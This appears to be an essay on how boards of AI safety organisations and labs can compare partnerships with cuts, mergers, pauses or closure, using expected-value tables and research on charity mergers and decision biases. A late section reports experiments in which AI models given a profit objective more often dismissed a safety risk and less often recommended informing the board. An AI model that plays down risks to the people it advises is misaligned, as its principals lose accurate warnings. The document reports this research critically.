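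In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote an open letter to lab researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and accepted that labs offer far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he thought the labs' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough. He also rejected the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that it must beat the others because only it would behave morally. In his view, no company or country is ready to build frontier AI safely.

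Bengio also had a place for the labs' researchers to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This gives him a reason to recruit them, though he is open about that. The funding also shows that public money can support serious technical work without a commercial partner. But Anthropic spent that much about every two days in the first half of 2026, and critics doubt that LawZero's approach can mature in time.

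The effect of a resignation depends on the job. A lab loses some speed when someone like Coxon leaves, at least until it hires a replacement, but it may lose some caution when a safety researcher leaves. Bengio's advice would work best if so many safety-minded people left that labs had to change or governments took notice. If only the most worried people leave, the least worried may end up deciding whether a model is safe. Benton's move to METR partly addresses this problem, because he can still examine labs' models there and can speak more freely about them.

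Amodei wants careful people to stay in the AI industry and the whole industry to slow down. In September he proposed that labs accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to acting alone only on the first proposal. On 6 December he wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A week earlier he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable, so he seems to have become a little more open to it.

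Critics suspect his motives. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company urging a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, had said in June that Anthropic was talking about an option it didn't plan to take (Outlook Business, *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*). A slowdown would suit a company that wanted to keep its lead, but Anthropic would still have to pay for compute while its growth slowed. The six-week delay is weak evidence that he means it.

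*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic should stop improving its models for three months, let outsiders verify the pause and ask others to join. Altman and Hassabis have both said they would stop if the others did, and three months seems too short for slower rivals to catch up. One commenter replied that a company can make this move only once and the attempt would probably fail, so Anthropic should keep gathering influence. That reply is hard to test because a lab can always say it will have more influence next year.

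Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent a joint pause. So labs that wanted to slow down together would probably need the government's help. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

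### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described a different way for a safety-focused lab to succeed. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

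Under its charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, so its survival was only a means to that end. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Together, these passages mean that a lab should stay at the frontier until a careful competitor no longer needs it to compete.

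In the simplest version of the race model, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if one of three equal labs joins another. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival that was safe enough and close enough to success was difficult to enforce. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, at the moment when its staff and investors had most to lose by stepping aside. The closest it is known to have come to doing so was its board's reported approach to Anthropic in November 2023, but nobody is known to have invoked the promise.

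In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause as a protection built into its structure, along with the profit cap it has since removed. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman had recently written that the answer to AGI's corrupting power was to share the technology widely so that nobody held "the ring". His argument is a reason to distrust a single winner, even a careful one, but dropping the promise also removes the only condition under which OpenAI had said it would stop competing.

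A lab that asks for a rescue because AI needs a careful developer should be able to say what would lead it to stand aside for a competitor. If its leaders believe no competitor could ever be careful enough, as Coxon says many at Anthropic do, no evidence about competitors would change their decision. A board could test that belief by writing down, before money is short, which rival it would help and what that rival would have to show, and by letting an outsider judge whether the rival had shown it.

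## How can a board compare a partnership with its alternatives?

A board that thinks its organisation is worth saving still has to decide whether a partnership is the best way to save it. It should compare the offer with its best alternative, which is seldom to carry on unchanged until the money runs out. Most alternatives take months to arrange, so a board that starts looking only when an offer arrives may be too late for several of them.

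### What each alternative needs and gives

An organisation can cut costs without anyone else's agreement, and a moderate cut can make its money last much longer. An organisation that spends $12 million a year, earns $6 million and has $6 million in the bank will run out of money in one year. If it cuts its spending by a quarter, its annual loss halves and its money lasts two years. A charity can often make that cut by dropping its weakest projects. A frontier lab that has signed fixed contracts for compute may have to cut mostly staff.

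A merger with a peer can preserve more of the work, because two organisations with similar purposes can share an office, managers and fundraisers. *Mergers as a Strategy for Success* (Haider, Cooper and Maktoufi, 2016) examined 25 charity mergers in the Chicago area through more than 100 interviews. In 88% of the mergers, participants from both sides thought the organisation was better off afterwards. That figure probably overstates the benefits of merging, because it covers only completed mergers and relies on participants' own judgement. A consultancy that specialises in restructuring charities also commissioned the study.

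The details of these mergers are more useful to a board than the success rate. In 80% of the mergers, the two charities already had a relationship, and in 44% donors paid part or most of the costs. Nearly all the mergers made it harder to keep staff. Financial problems come up particularly when one of the charities is struggling (Kellogg School of Management, 2016). A board that wants this option should therefore get to know possible partners, and donors who might pay for a merger, while the organisation still has plenty of money.

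Research in four American states found no overall increase in charity mergers between 2007 and 2012, although many people had expected a wave of them after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Haider and colleagues, some leaders put protecting their titles and positions first, and many people in the sector saw a merger as a sign of failure.

Public funding lets an organisation avoid taking money from a firm with a rival product, but there is little of it for AI safety and governments decide when to offer it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund's first round attracted more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund had £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Such a grant could pay for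 a small research team but wouldn't rescue an evaluator of METR's size, let alone a lab.

The UK AI Security Institute said that it would open a second funding round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. A charity that had counted on the second round would have had to find the money elsewhere. The fund is also only partly public. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it, so a charity that refuses money from labs would have to decide whether it could apply.

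Raising money from several funders protects an organisation against one of them changing its mind. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. An organisation with a single funder then has a 20% chance of losing all its income, while one with five equal funders who decide independently has about a 6% chance of losing more than half. If all five follow the same adviser, the risk goes back to 20%.

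Two small AI safety charities show how hard it can be to find that support. *Shutting down AI Safety Support* attributes that charity's closure to burnout and to running out of money while it waited for a funding decision. Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine learning researchers to move into safety, applied to every major funder of such work and several minor ones, and got little or no feedback. It had held one-to-one calls with 311 researchers. About half of them gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Arkose chose to close rather than change its work to suit funders.

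An organisation that starts winding down early enough can pass on much of what it has built. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* describes a charity that kept all 11 staff until late spring 2025 and gave them severance pay. Its leader asked major donors for extra money to finish work with clients and plan how to continue the mission elsewhere. Forced closures leave no time for this. In Devex's *Is there a good way for an NGO to go out of business?*, Camille Acey, who advises organisations facing closure, called the results of the US government's foreign aid cuts "frantic, confusing, hard to communicate". She also warned against rushing into a merger to avoid closing.

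The board should choose who takes over the work as carefully as it would choose a partner. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four large AI developers, then took over the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants could continue, but the developers' industry body now managed money for research into the safety of their products. The developers had helped to pay for the fund from the start, so the change was smaller than it would have been for a fund with no industry money.

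### An illustrative calculation

A board can use a simple expected-value calculation to see which of its beliefs the decision depends on. The numbers below are illustrative, and the board should replace them with its own estimates.

Suppose the organisation would be worth 100 to AI safety if it survived with its purpose intact. Without a deal it has a 30% chance of surviving. If it closes, its staff, data and remaining money pass to others and are worth 25. The expected value without a deal is:

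0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25 = 47.5

With a deal, the chance of survival rises to 90%, and the partner's money lets the organisation do more, so it could be worth up to 120. But the partner also pulls it away from its purpose. Mission fidelity, written f, is the share of the organisation's original value to safety that remains after the deal, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The expected value with a deal is:

0.9 × 120f + 0.1 × 25 = 108f + 2.5

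The two are equal when f is about 0.42. On these numbers, the board should sign if it expects to keep more than 42% of the organisation's value.

That calculation assumes that an organisation which has drifted completely is merely useless. It could also do harm, for instance by giving a careless product a reputation for safety or by adding a competitor to the race. Suppose the harm is 40(1 − f) if the organisation survives, so that complete drift costs 40. The deal is then worth:

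0.9 × [120f − 40(1 − f)] + 2.5 = 144f − 33.5

The break-even point rises to about 0.56.

Fidelity is also unlikely to stay the same for long. If it falls by 15% a year, it is 0.85 after one year, 0.44 after five and 0.20 after ten, and the ten year-end values average about 0.46. At that average, the deal passes the first test, with a value of about 52 against 47.5, but fails the second, with a value of 32. Two directors who agree about how fast the organisation will drift could therefore vote differently if one thinks a drifted organisation is useless and the other thinks it is dangerous.

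An average also gives each year equal weight. The deal passes both tests if the organisation's most important decisions come in the third year, when fidelity is 0.61, but fails both if they come in the tenth. A director who expects very powerful AI to arrive soon therefore has more reason to accept a partner whose influence will grow slowly.

The table shows how the break-even point moves when one input changes and the others stay the same. A higher break-even point makes the deal harder to justify.

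| Input changed | New value | Break-even f, no harm from drift | Break-even f, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Chance of survival without a deal (30%) | 10% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| | 50% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Value passed on at closure (25) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| | 50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Chance of survival with a deal (90%) | 70% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| | 100% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Value with the partner's money (120) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
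| | 150 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Harm from complete drift (40) | 20 | n/a | 0.50 |
| | 80 | n/a | 0.65 |

The speed of drift matters most. If fidelity falls by 5% a year, its ten-year average is 0.76, and the deal passes every test in the table. At 25% a year, the average is 0.28, and the deal fails or barely breaks even. With the original inputs, the deal stops being worthwhile at about 17% a year if drift does no harm, and at about 11% if it does. A board can't measure drift that precisely, so it should distrust a deal that is worthwhile only if its drift estimate is accurate to within a few percentage points.

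The chance of surviving alone and the value passed on at closure come next, and they matter equally over these ranges. A board can increase the value passed on largely on its own, by preparing a good handover. The chance of surviving with the deal matters least, although a partner is likely to stress it.

The calculation so far compares the deal with carrying on alone, which may be the wrong comparison. Suppose cuts would give the organisation a 60% chance of surviving in a smaller form worth 70. That option is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 52, slightly more than the deal with 15% drift. A board that didn't evaluate cuts would sign the deal even though cuts were the better option.

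Closing at once may also be better than carrying on alone. An orderly closure usually passes on more than a sudden one, and if it were worth 50, it would exceed the 47.5 the organisation could expect without a deal. People who think a careful frontier lab mostly speeds up the race may value its survival below 25, in which case they should prefer closure however good the partnership's terms are.

### What the calculation leaves out

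A board should first rule out any option that crosses its ethical limits, then compare the options that remain. For example, a board that refuses to help build fully autonomous weapons should reject a deal that requires it, even if the rest of the work would keep 90% of its value. If the board averaged these limits with other considerations, a large enough sum of money could outweigh any limit.

The calculation also assumes that the board must make a final choice now. Suppose the board thinks a partner is equally likely to be good, with fidelity of 0.8, or bad, with fidelity of 0.2. If drift does harm, signing now is worth 38.5, less than the 47.5 from carrying on alone, so the board should refuse. But if it could first find out which kind of partner it had, it would sign with a good one, worth 81.7, and refuse a bad one, for an average of about 65. A short trial contract that the organisation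 can leave might therefore be worth much more than a long one with slightly better terms.

Terms get worse as runway shrinks, which reduces the benefit of waiting. Suppose that during the trial the organisation's chance of surviving alone falls to 10%, and the partner uses its stronger position to demand terms that reduce fidelity by 0.1. The average then falls from 65 to about 50, and most of the benefit of waiting disappears. An organisation with two years of money has time to learn about a partner, but one with three months usually doesn't.

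Precedent is harder to put into numbers. If one evaluator lets a lab veto its reports, other labs will ask their evaluators for the same right, and the evaluators that refuse may lose access. The first evaluator's calculation doesn't include that harm, because it falls on others. Precedent can also do good, since the next organisation can cite a published limit that a large partner has already accepted.

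### Why boards misjudge these deals under pressure

Founders usually have personal reasons for wanting their organisation to survive. They may have given it ten years, and they would lose their jobs and perhaps their shares if it closed. A founder who privately values closure at 0 instead of 25 would accept a deal that kept only 28% of the organisation's value, and would still think of the decision as a sacrifice for the mission.

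Sunk costs, money and effort that can't be recovered, can also keep a board on a failing course. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for information technology projects. A lab's directors could make this mistake by paying for another year of training because the last three years cost so much.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) supports only part of the classic theory of escalation of commitment. In a repeat of a 1976 experiment, 400 people played executives of an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and others inherited a predecessor's choice. All then saw results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, people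 who had chosen it themselves gave it $8.4 million on average, compared with $7.0 million from people who had inherited the choice.

In the 1976 experiment, people gave more funding to a division after bad results, particularly when they had chosen it themselves. In the replication, people gave less after bad results, whoever had chosen the division. So people do seem to favour a strategy they chose, but they still respond to bad results. The participants had no money or reputation at stake, so the experiment is a weak guide to how founders behave.

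An organisation close to insolvency may also have a reason to take large gambles. Suppose a company has $50 million and owes $60 million, so its shareholders would get nothing if it closed today. It could bet everything on a project with a one in five chance of turning the $50 million into $100 million and a four in five chance of leaving only $10 million. The bet would reduce the $50 million to $28 million on average, and creditors would bear the loss. But shareholders would gain $8 million on average, because they would get $40 million if the project succeeded and still get nothing if it failed.

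Economists disagree about how often companies take on riskier investments as they approach financial distress. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found support for this behaviour in 40 years of data. Distressed firms invested more when volatility was higher, and their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found the opposite among 184 oil and gas companies. As these companies came closer to distress, they moved money away from exploratory wells, about 26% of which fail, compared with about 4% of development wells.

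The power of creditors may explain the difference. In Gilje's sample, companies reduced risk most when their banks had set more and stricter financial conditions. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) compares industrial firms hit by hurricanes with firms that were not hit. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier businesses with poor prospects. The most distressed firms did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had gained control.

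For an AI lab, the dangerous period may therefore come before the crisis, when money is getting tight but nobody outside has the power to object. A lab funded mostly by shareholders may never have a strict lender. If it did, the lender would care about repayment, so it might stop a reckless training run but would have little reason to stop the lab from shortening its safety tests.

Money trouble can weaken a company's precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the economics of financial distress to frontier AI companies. A company that mainly fears going out of business because it isn't profitable tends to take fewer precautions than one that mainly fears the cost of an accident. Studies in other industries have found that firms with thin margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. But they can't show that fear of going out of business is the cause,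 since these firms may be unable to pay for safety.

### Could an AI adviser correct these errors?

Directors may ask an AI model for a second opinion, since it has no shares or career to protect. Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) showed how an ordinary instruction can bias that opinion. Eight models played a financial assistant at an imaginary maker of cleaning products, and each read one report with a borderline safety or compliance problem. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a company expert pointed out that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board.

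In some trials the instructions added that the main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. They also warned against both mistakes, raising the alarm over routine matters and failing to report serious risks. Nothing told the models to play down danger. Over 3,600 trials, which included a second version of the profit instruction, the results were:

| | No stated objective | Maximise profit | Maximise profit, with the costs of both mistakes spelled out |
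|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that dismissed the risk, compared with no objective | n/a | 6.8 percentage points more | 5.4 percentage points more |
| Trials in which the model recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |

The models nearly always mentioned the risk in their reasoning, but when given a profit objective they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it. They also rated the same problem as less severe. A board that relied on such a model for advice might never learn that it had a decision to make.

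A second experiment tested other objectives on four of the models. "Maximise growth" and "maximise efficiency" had effects at least as large as the profit objective. Telling a model to pursue both profit and safety still increased dismissals of the risk by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. Telling it to pursue safety alone made almost no difference compared with giving it no objective. In a third experiment, which covered five industries, the effect was largest in advice on mergers and acquisitions, where the share of judgements that dismissed the risk rose from 42% to 62%.

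One could object that the models were only following instructions, but So replies that companies which ask for profit don't want their warnings suppressed, and that this was in the instructions. The effect exceeded 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but was close to zero for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. Every model raised the problem when it was serious and obvious, whatever the model's objective. All eight models are well behind today's best, and in a small follow-up, o4-mini's bias nearly disappeared when it reasoned for longer.

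Sunk costs can affect AI advice too. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave o4-mini an investment task like one given to people in 1976. Working alone, the model moved money away from the failing division. As an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division. But when two copies of the model had to agree as equals, they stuck with the failing choice in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one copy decided and the other only advised. When the instructions cast the model as a veteran executive with a divorce, college fees and stock options tied to the failing division, it gave that division 69% of the money on average.

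These experiments tested older models on invented companies, so a board can't assume its own adviser has the same faults. The board can easily check by asking the same question with no objective, then with a profit objective, then with the organisation's mission, and comparing the answers. It should also leave the founders' personal circumstances out of the instructions, and directors should read the original safety reports themselves.

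### A procedure for the board

The board should start negotiating while it can still refuse. The Charity Commission recommends that trustees in England and Wales compare their finances with their budget and forecasts at least once a month, according to Mondaq's *Revised guidance for trustees on how to manage their charity's finances*. One reasonable rule is to start looking for a partner when the remaining runway equals the time the slowest realistic alternative would take, plus the time needed to close properly. If a merger would take nine months and a wind-down four, the board should begin while it has at least 13 months of money left. An alternative counts only if the organisation can use it. DeepMind's founders, for example, had a backer ready but no way to leave Google.

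Before it sees an offer, the board should write down the terms it will refuse at any price (its red lines) and the events that would lead it to close the organisation (its closure triggers). A red line should be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "No partner may delay a safety report by more than 30 days"; "We will protect our independence" is too vague. A closure trigger might be cash falling below a set balance, the loss of access to models, or the departure of most of the senior researchers.

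The evidence for this step is indirect, but people who make a decision tend to favour it later, so it makes sense to set the conditions early and let someone other than the founders judge whether the organisation has met them. A written limit doesn't bind a board that can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training. Requiring a larger majority to change a limit, and publishing each change and the reasons for it, would make such changes harder.

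A closure trigger can also encourage the gambling it is meant to prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that if firms must close when their assets fall below a minimum, raising the minimum puts more of them close to failure. Managers near a cash trigger might similarly gamble to stay above it. The board could set a higher warning level, below which it must approve any large new risk. Reaching the trigger should start a short final search for help before the board decides to close. Sweet Briar's board, for example, voted to close before it knew what its supporters would give.

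The organisation should also hold a wind-down reserve. The Charity Commission sets no standard amount in *Charity reserves*, but it expects trustees to plan for the risk of unplanned closure. Trustees who keep little or nothing in reserve should have a strategy for closing in an orderly way.

Suppose a charity has $5.2 million, spends $500,000 a month and expects no income. It estimates that closing would cost $2.2 million: four months of reduced work at $350,000 a month, $600,000 in severance pay, and $200,000 for lawyers and data transfer. If it reserves that money, it can operate normally for six months rather than just over ten. Holding the reserve means stopping sooner, but it could increase the value passed on at closure. In the earlier calculation, raising that value from 25 to 50 increases the value of refusing the deal from 47.5 to 65.

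People who would gain from a deal should explain the facts, answer questions and leave before the vote. That includes anyone who would receive shares, a fee or a job from the partner, and employees who would lose their jobs in a closure. The Manhattan hospital's directors, for example, relied on an adviser whose fee depended on a deal. The Charity Commission considers dealing with conflicts of interest vital to acting in a charity's best interests. In a lab where every executive owns stock, this rule could leave nobody to vote, so the board needs some directors without a financial stake well before the lab needs a rescue.

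Someone should argue for closure, and experiments suggest it should be someone who favours it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three made a series of investment decisions. Groups whose members already disagreed were less likely to persist with a losing choice when they had a devil's advocate, appointed to argue against the group's preferred choice. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups reached more and better solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone played the part.

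The board could ask its most sceptical director to make the case, or hire an outsider who has closed an organisation before. That person needs full access to the accounts and enough time to write a specific closure plan that directors can compare with the deal. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. A board that expects to work closely with the founders afterwards should make clear that it assigned the role.

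If the board signs, it should review drift on dates it sets in advance and before each major model release, because annual reviews alone may be too slow. Directors can check specific facts, such as how much compute the safety team received, how many delays it requested and how many it got, and whether the partner withheld any reports. They shouldn't expect to measure fidelity directly. After two years, fidelity would be 0.72 with 15% annual drift and 0.79 with 11%, and nobody could tell those apart.

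No study cited here tests whether such reviews prevent drift, so this last step rests on judgement. A review is unlikely to change much unless the board can act on a bad result. Before signing, the board should decide which findings would lead it to renegotiate or leave, and check that the contract allows it to leave and that the wind-down reserve is still there.
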